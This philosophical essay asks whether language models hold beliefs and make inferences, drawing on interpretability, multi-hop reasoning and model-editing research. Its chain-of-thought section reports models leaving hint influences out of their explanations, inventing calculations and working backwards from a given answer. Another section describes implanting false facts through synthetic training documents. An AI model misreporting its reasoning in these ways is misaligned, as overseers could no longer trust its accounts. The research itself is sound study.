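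The number of propositions is also a problem. Someone who believes that moving the queen to f8 will win is arguably also disposed to accept that either this move will win or the moon is made of cheese, along with endlessly many similar claims. No log could list all these beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only the most significant attitudes, but Tsvetkov points out that attitudes with little effect individually can matter a great deal together. She sees more promise in the idea that networks, like people, may not draw most of the consequences of what they believe. For example, one network gave correct directions through Manhattan, but the map that researchers reconstructed from those directions contained impossible streets. For a representationalist, the endless list is a bigger problem for the log than for the claim that the system has beliefs, because beliefs that follow easily from others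 can be tacit.

### Activations and standing beliefs

Most activations last for only part of one forward pass, whereas a belief that Paris is the capital of France should last much longer. Chalmers suggests, roughly, that a network's occurrent attitudes are in its activations and its standing attitudes are in its weights. He prefers to call an occurrent belief a judgment.

On this division, an activation could be an occurrent thought, or a standing belief in use, but hardly the standing belief itself. A model has no activations when nobody is using it, so if the activation were the standing belief, the model would lose its belief about Paris whenever it was idle. A company may also run thousands of conversations with the same weights at once, and each would contain its own belief about Paris. If an engineer erased the activation in one of them, the model could compute it again the next time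 Paris came up, so the erasure wouldn't have changed what the model believes.

Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions support the same conclusion. A single activation can be accurate, and the model can use it, but it can't be coherent or uniform by itself. To test for coherence, researchers have to compare the activations for a sentence, its negation and its rewordings, which come from different forward passes. Only a lasting tendency to mark sentences in a certain way can pass such a test, and the activations are manifestations of that tendency. Herrmann and Levinstein are therefore closer to the dispositional view than their interest in the inside of a model suggests, although their dispositions include what happens inside the model as well as what it writes.

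Tsvetkov makes a related objection to a log that contains only occurrent attitudes. A harmful stereotype encoded in a model's weights can skew its choice of words even if the model never actively represents the stereotype. The log would then omit part of the explanation for what the model wrote. This objection leaves open whether the weights contain the stereotype as a separate belief.

Some activations outlast a forward pass. After Anna mentions her nut allergy, later passes in the conversation keep using the cached activations for those words. Among activations, these are the best candidates for standing beliefs, since they persist and can affect many different answers. But the program can rebuild the cache from the text, so the model doesn't depend on any particular set of activations. A representationalist can accept this, because we say a computer's main memory has stored the same number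 all day even though it rewrites its contents many times a second. Similarly, throughout Anna's conversation, the model has activations with this content whenever it needs them, even if the program has rebuilt them.

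## Whether inferring takes time, and whether a forward pass contains steps

Most philosophers who write about inferring call it a process, unlike a belief, which can last for years while nothing happens. A forward pass is also a process, so the two seem to match. But some philosophers deny that inferring takes any time. If they are right, no forward pass is an inference, because every forward pass takes some time.

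### Adding up a week's receipts

Kietzmann (2021), in *Inference Is Not a Process*, argues that inferring can't be a process because processes take time and inferences can't. He presents both claims as observations about our concepts, so timing people's inferences couldn't refute them. If a psychologist found that people need two seconds to get from "it rained" to "the streets are wet", Kietzmann would have to say that they used the time for something else, such as understanding the question. He discusses only conscious, active revision of belief, so his argument doesn't cover Helmholtz's unconscious inferences.

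When Kietzmann presented the argument to an audience, someone offered a counterexample. Suppose a shopkeeper sees from her records that she took $429.24 on Monday. She looks up Tuesday's takings and adds them in her head, then does the same for each later day until she concludes that she took $1,943.74 in the week. By then she may have forgotten Monday's figure, or wrongly believe that it was $233.39. She seems to have inferred the total from her beliefs about all the days, although she never had them all in mind together, and inferring it took her a while.

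Kietzmann replies that she worked in steps. She got $513.14 from the first two figures, then $1,151.33 from that subtotal and Wednesday's figure, and so on. At each step, she needed to have in mind both amounts she was adding. On this account, she made several inferences with pauses between them, and it didn't matter if she forgot Monday's figure once it was part of a subtotal.

The reply explains how she can forget a premise, but it doesn't show that each step took no time. She could keep $429.24 and $83.90 in mind for ten seconds while she adds them column by column. Kietzmann could treat each column as a separate step, leaving only sums like 4 + 0, which she simply knows. She couldn't describe any stages within such a step, but it might still take a tenth of a second. Dividing the work this finely also means that most of what we ordinarily call working something out happens between the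 inferences rather than in them.

### Inferring and deducing

Rumfitt (2011), in *Inference, Deduction, Logic*, uses "deducing" for the activity of tracing out what some premises imply, and "inferring" for accepting a conclusion as a result of reflecting on something else one accepts. Deducing takes time and is under a person's control. An examiner can tell a student to deduce one theorem from another, and the student can try and fail. But Rumfitt thinks it makes no sense to tell someone to try to infer "it is either raining or snowing" from "it is raining". He concludes that inferring isn't an achievement either, since a person can try for an achievement.

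People can deduce without inferring. In his chapter in Bengson and Moffett's collection *Knowing How*, Rumfitt mentions a teacher who begins Euclid's proof with "Suppose there were a greatest prime number" and deduces consequences from this premise while knowing that it is false. People can also infer without deducing. If a man's colleagues say nothing about his proposal, he may infer that they have no objections because that best explains their silence, even though their silence doesn't imply it.

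*Reasoning and Deducing* (Valaris 2019) makes a similar division. Valaris says most philosophers think of reasoning as a mental process that operates on contents and consists in revising some attitudes in light of others. He argues that no single mental phenomenon fits both parts of this description, and he distinguishes deducing, which operates on contents, from inferring, which revises attitudes.

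The distinction matters for machines because deducing doesn't require belief. A system that traced what follows from "Dallas is in Texas" might be deducing even if it accepted nothing. But Rumfitt's deducer takes on a task and can do it carefully or carelessly, while the spam filter can't take more care over one message than over another. The filter's forward pass takes time, as deducing does, but nobody controls it in the way a deducer controls deducing.

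### Explaining the process first

In *The process of inference*, Christopher Mole agrees with the majority that inferring happens over time, but rejects the usual explanation of how. That explanation starts with what belief states are and then identifies inferences with certain changes in them. Mole thinks it faces problems that cannot be solved, and that earlier philosophers were right to treat mental events and processes as more basic than states.

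Mole sets out the idea informally in blog posts about his book *The Unexplained Intellect*. He says that having belief states isn't enough for an inference, even if they come in the right order and cause one another, just as hearing a series of notes isn't enough for hearing a melody. He compares beliefs with husbands. We can't explain what a husband is before we explain marriage, because a husband is someone who stands in that relation. In the same way, he thinks, we have to explain mental states by what they contribute to events such as finding something out. In another post in the series, he complains that philosophers came to picture the mind as a hoard of sentences and so underestimated inferences, actions and encounters with the world.

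Mole's main argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. He holds that a theory with purely static foundations would make our capacity for intelligence puzzling. His comparison with husbands is less persuasive than he needs it to be, because it assumes what he has to prove. "Husband" is plainly defined by marriage, but someone who takes belief to be a pattern of dispositions would deny that belief is defined by inference, and would credit a person with a belief however she came to have it.

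### What the length of a forward pass shows

A forward pass takes time, but so does looking up an answer in the two-row table, so the pass's duration is no evidence that the system inferred anything. Even if we knew on other grounds that it had, the duration would not show that inferring takes time, because Kietzmann could say that the pass led up to the inference, as a train journey leads up to an arrival. How long a pass takes also depends mainly on who or what carries it out.

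Intermediate results like the shopkeeper's subtotals are a better thing to look for. She got $513.14 from one sum and used it in the next. If a network computes an intermediate result during a forward pass and then uses it to compute the answer, the pass has a structure like her addition, whether or not each step takes time. Mole would say that this still gives us only states and the causal links between them. But even he would want to know what those states contribute to, and experiments can help us find out.

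The spam filter is too simple for such an experiment because its intermediate number, the sum of 1.61, is already the answer in a different form. A language model has dozens of layers between its input and output, and it can answer questions that a person would answer in two steps.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

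To find out, the researchers had to separate the overlapping concepts inside the network. They trained a replacement for parts of the model that uses 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at any one time, and many respond to a recognisable concept. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, grouped features with related meanings, and traced which groups influenced which. In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" group activated the "Texas" group, and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "say Austin".

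The diagram describes the replacement, and the original model might work differently. So the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original, having fixed the labels and groups beforehand. These were the main results:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
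| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Replacing "Texas" is the most informative test, because the answer followed the altered middle step even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". In the same way, the shopkeeper's total would follow a wrong subtotal even if all the daily figures were right. The two suppression tests at the top of the table also show that the network handles the state and the request for a capital separately, since it can lose either one and keep the other.

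Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that the model combines independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The research paper more cautiously reports that two-step reasoning coexists with a "shortcut", so the model seems to reach the answer "Austin" both in two steps and by the shortcut at once.

Lindsey and colleagues' study shows that a forward pass can contain an intermediate result that affects the answer, but not how often this happens. They say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. When they replaced Texas with a concept that was not a US state, they also had to make some swaps stronger before the answer changed.

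Later experiments have found similar effects elsewhere. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) studies a vision-language model, which takes images and text. When the researchers showed it the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital, it answered "Ottawa, Ontario". When they altered the activations related to the country, it answered "Athens, Attica". They did not alter the words of the final answer, so they were not simply inserting the new one. Across 40 questions of six kinds about capitals, altering the country alone could redirect the answer, and altering the capital as well gave better control. If the first alteration had fully replaced the country, and the capital depended only on the country, the second should have made no difference. Either the first alteration was incomplete, or some information took another route.

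Many such swaps with the Jacobian lens failed. A failed swap is hard to interpret because the network might not have used the middle step, or the researchers might have changed only part of the network's representation of that step.

### Knowing two facts without being able to combine them

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a network themselves, so that they know what it has learned. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses this approach for longer chains of facts. Naming the mother of the teacher of Ann's boss takes three lookups, called hops, to find the boss, then the teacher, then the mother. The researchers trained a probe for each hop to read the middle answer from the activations. They then disturbed one middle answer at a time, using a question that differed at that hop but had the same answers at the others, and averaged the effect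 over 3,000 unseen questions. They concluded that the models look up the middle answers one after another in successive layers. Longer chains therefore need more layers, and the models learned to handle them only with a lot of training data.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more surprising limit. They trained an eight-layer network on invented facts, each of which linked one entity to another by a relation, as "capital" links Texas to Austin. The network learned every fact on its own. It also practised two-hop questions, but only some of the facts appeared in those. The researchers then tested it on combinations that it had never seen:

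| Had it practised the first fact in two-hop questions? | Had it practised the second? | Result on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect accuracy after long training |
| No | Yes | Some improvement, later in training |
| Yes | No | Close to chance |
| No | No | Close to chance |

If the second fact had never appeared in a two-hop question, the network could know both facts and still be unable to combine them.

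Zhang and colleagues first checked whether the network computed the middle entity, and found that it usually had by layer 5. They then replaced its representation of that entity with one taken from a different fact about the same entity. In the Texas example, this would be like taking the network's representation of Texas from a question about Houston and using it in the question about Dallas. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later it usually didn't, and this change coincided with the improvement on new combinations. The network had apparently come to represent an entity in the same way whatever fact led to it. When the researchers instead added random noise to the representation, performance fell, so the network was using it.

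The difficulty was in the second hop. If someone asks only for the capital of Texas, the lower layers find Austin and the upper layers just convert it into an output. In the question about Dallas, the lower layers find Texas, so the upper layers have to find Austin. They had learned to do this only for facts that appeared as the second hop during training. For one-hop questions, a linear formula could predict the last layer's activations almost perfectly from those in layer 5. It did much worse for two-hop questions, so the upper layers must have been doing something more complicated.

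The researchers then gave the bottom four layers and the top four the same weights, so that the network ran through one set of layers twice. The layers that found the middle entity on the first run could then find the answer on the second, and the network succeeded with all four kinds of question. The ordinary network therefore had the facts it needed but could not look up the second after finding the first.

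This result bears on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement that an inferential rule apply whatever the thoughts are about. Someone who can combine "Dallas is in Texas" with "the capital of Texas is Austin" can usually combine any two such facts she knows. The ordinary network couldn't, so its two-hop answers depended on learned links between particular contents. The network with shared weights did better, although this doesn't show that it moves between sentence-like representations. Large language models are trained on far more text in which people combine facts, and this training may have covered most of the facts that anyone is likely to ask about. Their success with Dallas is therefore weak evidence that they could combine two facts that were never combined in training.

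### Steps out of order

Even when a forward pass includes intermediate results, they may not come in the order a person would work them out. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports cases where facts become available in the layers in a different order from the hops. The paper argues that recalling one fact after another up the layers can't explain this. It proposes that the network also recalls facts across the text, as the accumulated context makes them more likely, and that the two kinds of recall reinforce each other. For example, "Dallas" and "capital" together might make "Austin" more likely before the network has recalled "Texas".

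Arithmetic is an example with no single order. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another calculates that its last digit is 5. The network combines the two results to get 95. Neither path supplies a premise for the other. The shopkeeper adds differently, but both results have to be available when the network combines them, as Kietzmann requires of premises.

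But Kietzmann requires premises to be present to a mind, and a number can be available to a program without being present to anyone. The Bayes version of the spam filter holds 0.08 and 0.096 in memory when it divides one by the other. If holding them in memory were enough, every division would be an inference. The experiments can show that a network computes an intermediate result and uses it, but they don't show that anyone takes that result to support the answer, as Boghossian's taking condition requires.

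### Reasoning written out as text

Since late 2024, many language models have written out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and they call models trained to produce it reasoning models. The model runs a forward pass to produce each token, which then becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the number of steps. A model could write down the shopkeeper's $513.14 and use it later without going back to Monday's figure.

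Writing out a chain of thought clearly takes time and has phases. Someone could stop it after 200 tokens and continue the next day. *On the Processuality of Thought* treats this as a mark of activity. Thinking about whether something is so can go on for a while, stop and resume, while judging that it is so has no duration. By this standard, writing out a chain of thought is like thinking about a question. It is also closer than a forward pass to what Rumfitt calls deducing, since a model can write "suppose x is even", derive a contradiction and start again without ever having asserted that x is even.

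A written step is part of working something out only if it affects what comes later. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model really arrived at its answer, and they have several ways of testing this. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that we can apply to this example:

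- Ask for the answer without the steps. If it is still 408, the model may not have needed them.
- Change 340 to 350. If the model relies on the steps, its answer should become 418.
- Replace the steps with meaningless tokens. If the answer is still 408, the content of the steps wasn't needed.
- Reword the steps without changing their meaning. The answer should stay the same, and if it changes, the model was relying on something other than what the steps mean.

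An unchanged answer doesn't always mean the model didn't use the text. A careful person who found 350 in her notes might realise it was wrong and carry on with 340. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, mentions "silent error corrections", in which a model corrects a mistake internally but leaves it in the text. The text is then an inaccurate record, although the model may have used most of it.

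Another method is to look for influences that the text leaves out. Researchers add a hint at the answer to the question, or reorder the options in a multiple-choice test, and see whether the model's answer changes. According to the survey, models often follow such cues without mentioning them, and write logical-sounding derivations of the resulting answers. *Position* (2026) describes a test of the reasons the text gives. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, researchers can raise the income and see whether the decision changes as the stated reason implies.

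The results vary between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. But that comparison used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, a suggestion of what the user believes. Developers have since released much stronger models. Researchers also summarise the earlier work differently. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports evidence that chains of thought may be less faithful in larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models are generally more faithful.

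The difficulty of the problem also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites Boppana and colleagues, who found that a model can go on writing steps long after it has settled on its answer. Writing those later steps takes time and has phases, but it plays no part in reaching the answer, so it doesn't count as inferring merely because the text looks like an argument.

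However, even when a model has to calculate an answer, its written explanation may not be faithful. When Claude found the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers saw features for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in its explanation. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which was too hard for it, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer.

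These failures differ in what they imply about whether the written steps produced the answer. A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation may still have used the steps it wrote, just as a student who has glanced at a neighbour's answer may still check it properly. A model that made up its cosine calculation didn't use those steps. When Claude worked backwards, the steps did depend on one another, but it had chosen them to fit an answer it already had, so they can't have led it to that answer.

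## Whether single beliefs can be picked out in the weights

We usually assume we can ask which of a person's beliefs led her to a conclusion. That question makes sense only if her beliefs are separate enough to have separate effects. A network's weights persist as beliefs do, but they don't seem to be separate in this way, because training adjusts them together and the same weights help produce answers on many subjects. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like such a network, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them.

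### Clouseau and the butler

In one example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, so he concludes that the butler is lying, though either belief alone would have been enough. On the common-sense view, he may have relied on the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both, and one of these answers is usually correct even if nobody can find out which.

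Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the assumption that each belief is a separate state with its own content and its own causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour. They find this assumption in how we talk about forgetting. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. He needs to know something about keys and refrigerators to have that belief, but given that background, he can gain or lose it by itself.

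Strictly speaking, nobody loses exactly one belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a man who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. She still accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity.

In most computer models of memory before the 1980s, single beliefs were easy to pick out. A "semantic network", for example, gives each stored proposition its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the others, and can check whether the program used that node to answer a question.

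### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units (units between the input and the output) and one output unit. Each proposition was a string of sixteen digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it was supposed to have. These are some of them, with the one proposition that they later added:

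| Proposition | Input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 00001111 | True |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 00001111 | True |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 00110000 | True |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 00111111 | False |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 11001000 | True |

Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither was among the sixteen, so it hadn't simply memorised the list.

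A network of this size has 73 weights and biases. An input digit of 0 cancels the weights attached to it, so "Dogs have fur", which has eight 1s, uses 41 of the 73. Of those 41, 33 also contribute to the answer for "Cats have fur". Ramsey and colleagues concluded that no part of the network stores "Dogs have fur", and that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of that proposition helped to produce a particular answer, though we do ask that kind of question about Clouseau.

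They then trained Network B the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the new proposition.

Psychologists and ordinary people treat those who believe that dogs have fur as a group about whom they can generalise. Ramsey and colleagues also argued that a theory of neural networks could not do the same for networks that "believe" it. Both of their networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But according to Ramsey and colleagues, the weights of all these networks have nothing in common that such a theory could describe.

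Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion is conditional and applies only to networks that meet three requirements. The information must be spread across many weights, the hidden units must have no obvious meaning of their own, and the network must be a theory of how people think, not of the brain tissue that does the thinking. The researchers took no position on whether human memory is like this, and noted that someone certain that people have beliefs can treat the argument as a reason to reject such networks as models of memory.

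The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it seems. Training normally starts from random weights, and two networks trained on identical lists can end up with very different weights if they start from different ones. So the differences between A and B may have little to do with fish eggs. A more informative test would be whether anyone can change the weights of the trained Network A so that it gives a new answer to one question and its old answers to all the rest.

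### Changing one answer when every weight is shared

Sharing weights doesn't rule this out, as an even smaller network shows. Suppose it has two inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. A positive total means "true" and a negative one means "false". We can compare its answers before and after a change in the weights:

| Proposition | Input | Output with weights 2 and 1 | Output with weights 1 and 2 |
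|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (1, 1) | 3 (true) | 3 (true) |
| Fish have eggs | (1, −1) | 1 (true) | −1 (false) |
| Cats have paws | (3, −2) | 4 (true) | −1 (false) |

Both weights contribute to every output, so neither stores a single proposition. But lowering one weight by 1 and raising the other by 1 reverses the answer about fish without affecting the answer about dogs, because the two changes cancel for dogs.

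The change also reverses the answer about cats' paws, whose input overlaps with the input for fish eggs. With only two weights, the network can't keep three answers independent. A network with more weights can keep more answers independent, but changing one answer can still affect others with overlapping inputs.

We can tell which stored item affects a given output. The weights 2 and 1 are the sum of two patterns, (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For "Dogs have fur", the first pattern contributes 3 to the output and the second contributes 0. For "Fish have eggs", the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Both weights are active in both cases, but only one pattern affects each output.

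Forster and Saidel (1994) made a reply of this kind in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the connections encoding one representation are active, everything else those connections encode is active too, and they presented a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

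A critic could object that such patterns are separate only on paper, and that nothing can be both distributed and separate. The weights of the two-weight network, (2, 1), are the sum of (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), but they are also the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1). Still, there is a reason to prefer the first division, because it shows which change in the weights will affect which answer, and the second doesn't. The harder problem is that Network A has hidden units with a nonlinear function, so contributions no longer simply add up, and there may be no such neat division.

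Ramsey and colleagues considered whether a neural network might store beliefs in a hidden code. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but somebody who knows the system can still erase that sentence alone. They admitted that they couldn't rule out a similar code in neural networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely.

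### Clark's test and Egan's gene

The philosopher Andy Clark thought we could identify the beliefs that cause an action without finding any separate part of the network. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich explains the proposal with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. The man wouldn't have dialled if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So on Clark's view, the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not.

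Stich answers with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau concluded that the butler was lying because of his belief about the train, and his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the belief about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. By Clark's test, the belief about the train wasn't a cause, although it was. Such a case isn't unusual, because people often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion.

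Stich's objection defeats the test as Clark stated it, but researchers can now examine how a network reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Lindsey and colleagues' experiment with Texas, for example, suggested that the model reached "Austin" both in two steps and by a shortcut, as Clouseau would if he relied on both beliefs. Such evidence can show which route a network took even if it would have reached the same answer without that route. The question that Ramsey and colleagues called senseless for Network A therefore has an answer in at least some networks. But that answer is about activations, and working out which stored fact produced them takes a further step.

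Egan objects to a different part of the argument, where Ramsey and colleagues claim that because no separate part of the network represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. That follows only if a representation has to be a separate part to have effects, which they never show. She adds that a state can be separate in one science without being separate in a more basic one. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if biochemistry has no law about the particular structure that makes it up. A price rise may be a clearer example, since it can cause people to buy less bread even though there are no laws of physics about prices.

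In her view, people ordinarily take beliefs to be internal causes of behaviour, without assuming anything about how the brain realises them. Children can explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have a theory of how the brain stores beliefs. Her account still excludes some systems that behave like believers. If Martians controlled every movement of a human-seeming robot by remote control, the robot would have no beliefs of its own to cause its behaviour.

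Egan shows that Ramsey and colleagues can't reach their conclusion just by looking at the weights and not seeing beliefs there. But it doesn't follow that a given network has separate beliefs at some higher level. To show that, someone would have to find states that can be gained or lost one at a time and that have the right effects.

### No separate beliefs, or no beliefs

Van Gelder argues in *Not The Mind's New Science?* that if nobody ever finds such states, we should conclude that beliefs aren't separate internal states, not that beliefs don't exist. We are more certain that people have beliefs than we are of any theory of what beliefs are, so if a theory conflicts with what we find in the head, we should change the theory. He recommends views like Ryle's and Dennett's instead.

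Ramsey and colleagues discussed a related suggestion, that a network's belief is its disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations. Unlike the pattern itself, such a disposition can last as long as a standing belief. But they replied that a network's dispositions aren't separable, because the same weights produce them all. We still couldn't say, then, that Clouseau used one belief and not the other. Someone who follows Ryle can accept this and say that there isn't always an answer to which belief Clouseau used. This view keeps beliefs but gives up part of what common sense says about them.

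A theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets were real. In other cases we decide that the thing never existed, as with phlogiston, the substance chemists before Lavoisier used to explain burning. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would turn out to be like phlogiston if their kind of network was right, though they conceded that this was a judgment call. Stich soon changed his mind. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he argues that a list of errors in common-sense psychology can't show that there are no beliefs without a theory of what makes a word refer to something, and he doubts that there is a correct theory for cases like this. He came to think that the claim "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false.

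Clark also moved towards Dennett, but added two conditions. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark requires believers to be able to judge that they have misapplied a concept and to have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replies that his cat probably can't make such a judgement, though several members of his family would insist that it has beliefs. He also complains that philosophers, including himself, had been announcing what ordinary people think about belief without researching the question.

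So the claim that a network has no separate beliefs and the claim that it has no beliefs need different evidence. Experiments on weights directly test only the first claim. They don't depend on whether human memory is like Network A, since the question is about the networks.

### Editing a fact

"Model editing" means changing a trained model's weights to alter one fact it has learned without changing the rest. If it worked perfectly, a model could lose a single fact, as Henry lost the one about his keys.

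Early researchers tried to locate a fact in a model's weights and then change it there. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing. They disrupted a model's activations for the subject of a sentence, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The activations that did so were concentrated in certain middle layers, and by changing the weights in one of these layers, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had not located it.

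As Ramsey and colleagues would have expected, this result counts against the idea that a fact is stored in a single place in the weights. It doesn't rule out changing facts one at a time. In the two-weight network, we changed the answer about fish without finding any weight that stored it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in ordinary training. They used 24 false facts, which ranged from the plausible (a golfer's turning down an offer in 2022) to the absurd (gravity's following an inverse cube law). They implanted them one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model made by Meta, and compared three methods:

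- A prompt that presents the fact as convincingly as possible. They had another model write twenty such prompts and used the best one.
- AlphaEdit, a recent method of editing weights directly. It chooses changes that should cancel out for other facts, as ours did for "Dogs have fur".
- Further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that take the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

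The researchers also asked questions that didn't mention the false fact, to see whether its consequences had changed. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, not 350 °F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given a prompt or trained on documents usually answered as if the false fact were true, though absurd facts influenced practical tasks less. Models edited with AlphaEdit often picked up only one aspect or consequence of the fact.

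The researchers then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Absurd facts were again the exception, and their internal representations also remained distinguishable from those of facts learned in ordinary training.

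These results affect different parts of propositional modularity. AlphaEdit can change a model's answer without giving the new answer the role in reasoning that a belief would have, so a successful edit doesn't show that anyone has found a belief. The document-trained models come much closer to having one, because a single training run changed their code, safety advice and estimates, all in the direction that the false fact would support. That is evidence against the claim that a network with distributed weights can't acquire a state with a belief's causal role.

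But the networks acquired more than one proposition. The documents presented a detailed story in which the fact was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. The researchers included this detail deliberately, because the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, leaves open whether a year is still the same length. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, so the researchers had to break each story into many small edits, which may partly explain why it did badly. The experiment therefore shows that a network can gain a cluster of related beliefs, as Egan's point about the unplugged phone would lead us to expect of people too.

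Some implanted facts also lacked a single causal role. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A simple yes or no to whether the model believes the law would fit only one of these responses. The model is more like Schwitzgebel's in-between cases than like Henry, who either remembers where his keys are or doesn't.

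### What else changes

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked more closely at side effects. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller language model, each on documents about one false fact. They used the Jacobian lens, the method described earlier for reading words from activations, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as a model processed a fact. In the original model, these words appeared strongly for false facts. In a trained copy, they still appeared strongly for other false facts but not for the implanted one. The training had changed how the model treated that one fact, without making it accept false facts in general.

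Training on documents about a single fact also had a broader effect. It weakened the models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones, though scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The researchers measured this ability by asking the models whether various things were real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or a river the researchers had made up.

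This damage supports Ramsey and colleagues' description of how networks store information, because changing one fact also altered something logically unrelated to it. But it doesn't support their conclusion that there are no separate states at all. The models still treated the implanted fact differently from other false facts, so the separation is a matter of degree. Human beliefs may not be perfectly separate either, since someone who comes to believe one conspiracy theory may become more inclined to believe others.

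Sutradhar and Roger's main aim was to avoid training a new model for every fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each time putting the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt. They then gave it facts that it had never seen in training and counted how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt as its source:

| Facts used in training | Answers that acted on a new fact as the model's own knowledge |
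|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

These figures are for simple questions, and the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. When challenged, the model stopped answering in line with its facts more easily than the copies trained on one fact each. Further training that rewarded it for not mentioning the prompt raised its scores, but the researchers warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training targeted what the scores measure.

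In this model, facts are separate because each is a sentence in the prompt that a user can add or delete. The weights store a general tendency to treat whatever is in that place as known, but none of the new facts themselves. The weights and the text together best satisfy propositional modularity, because the text already consists of sentences. This separation is no evidence that the thousands of facts a model learns in ordinary training are separate in its weights.

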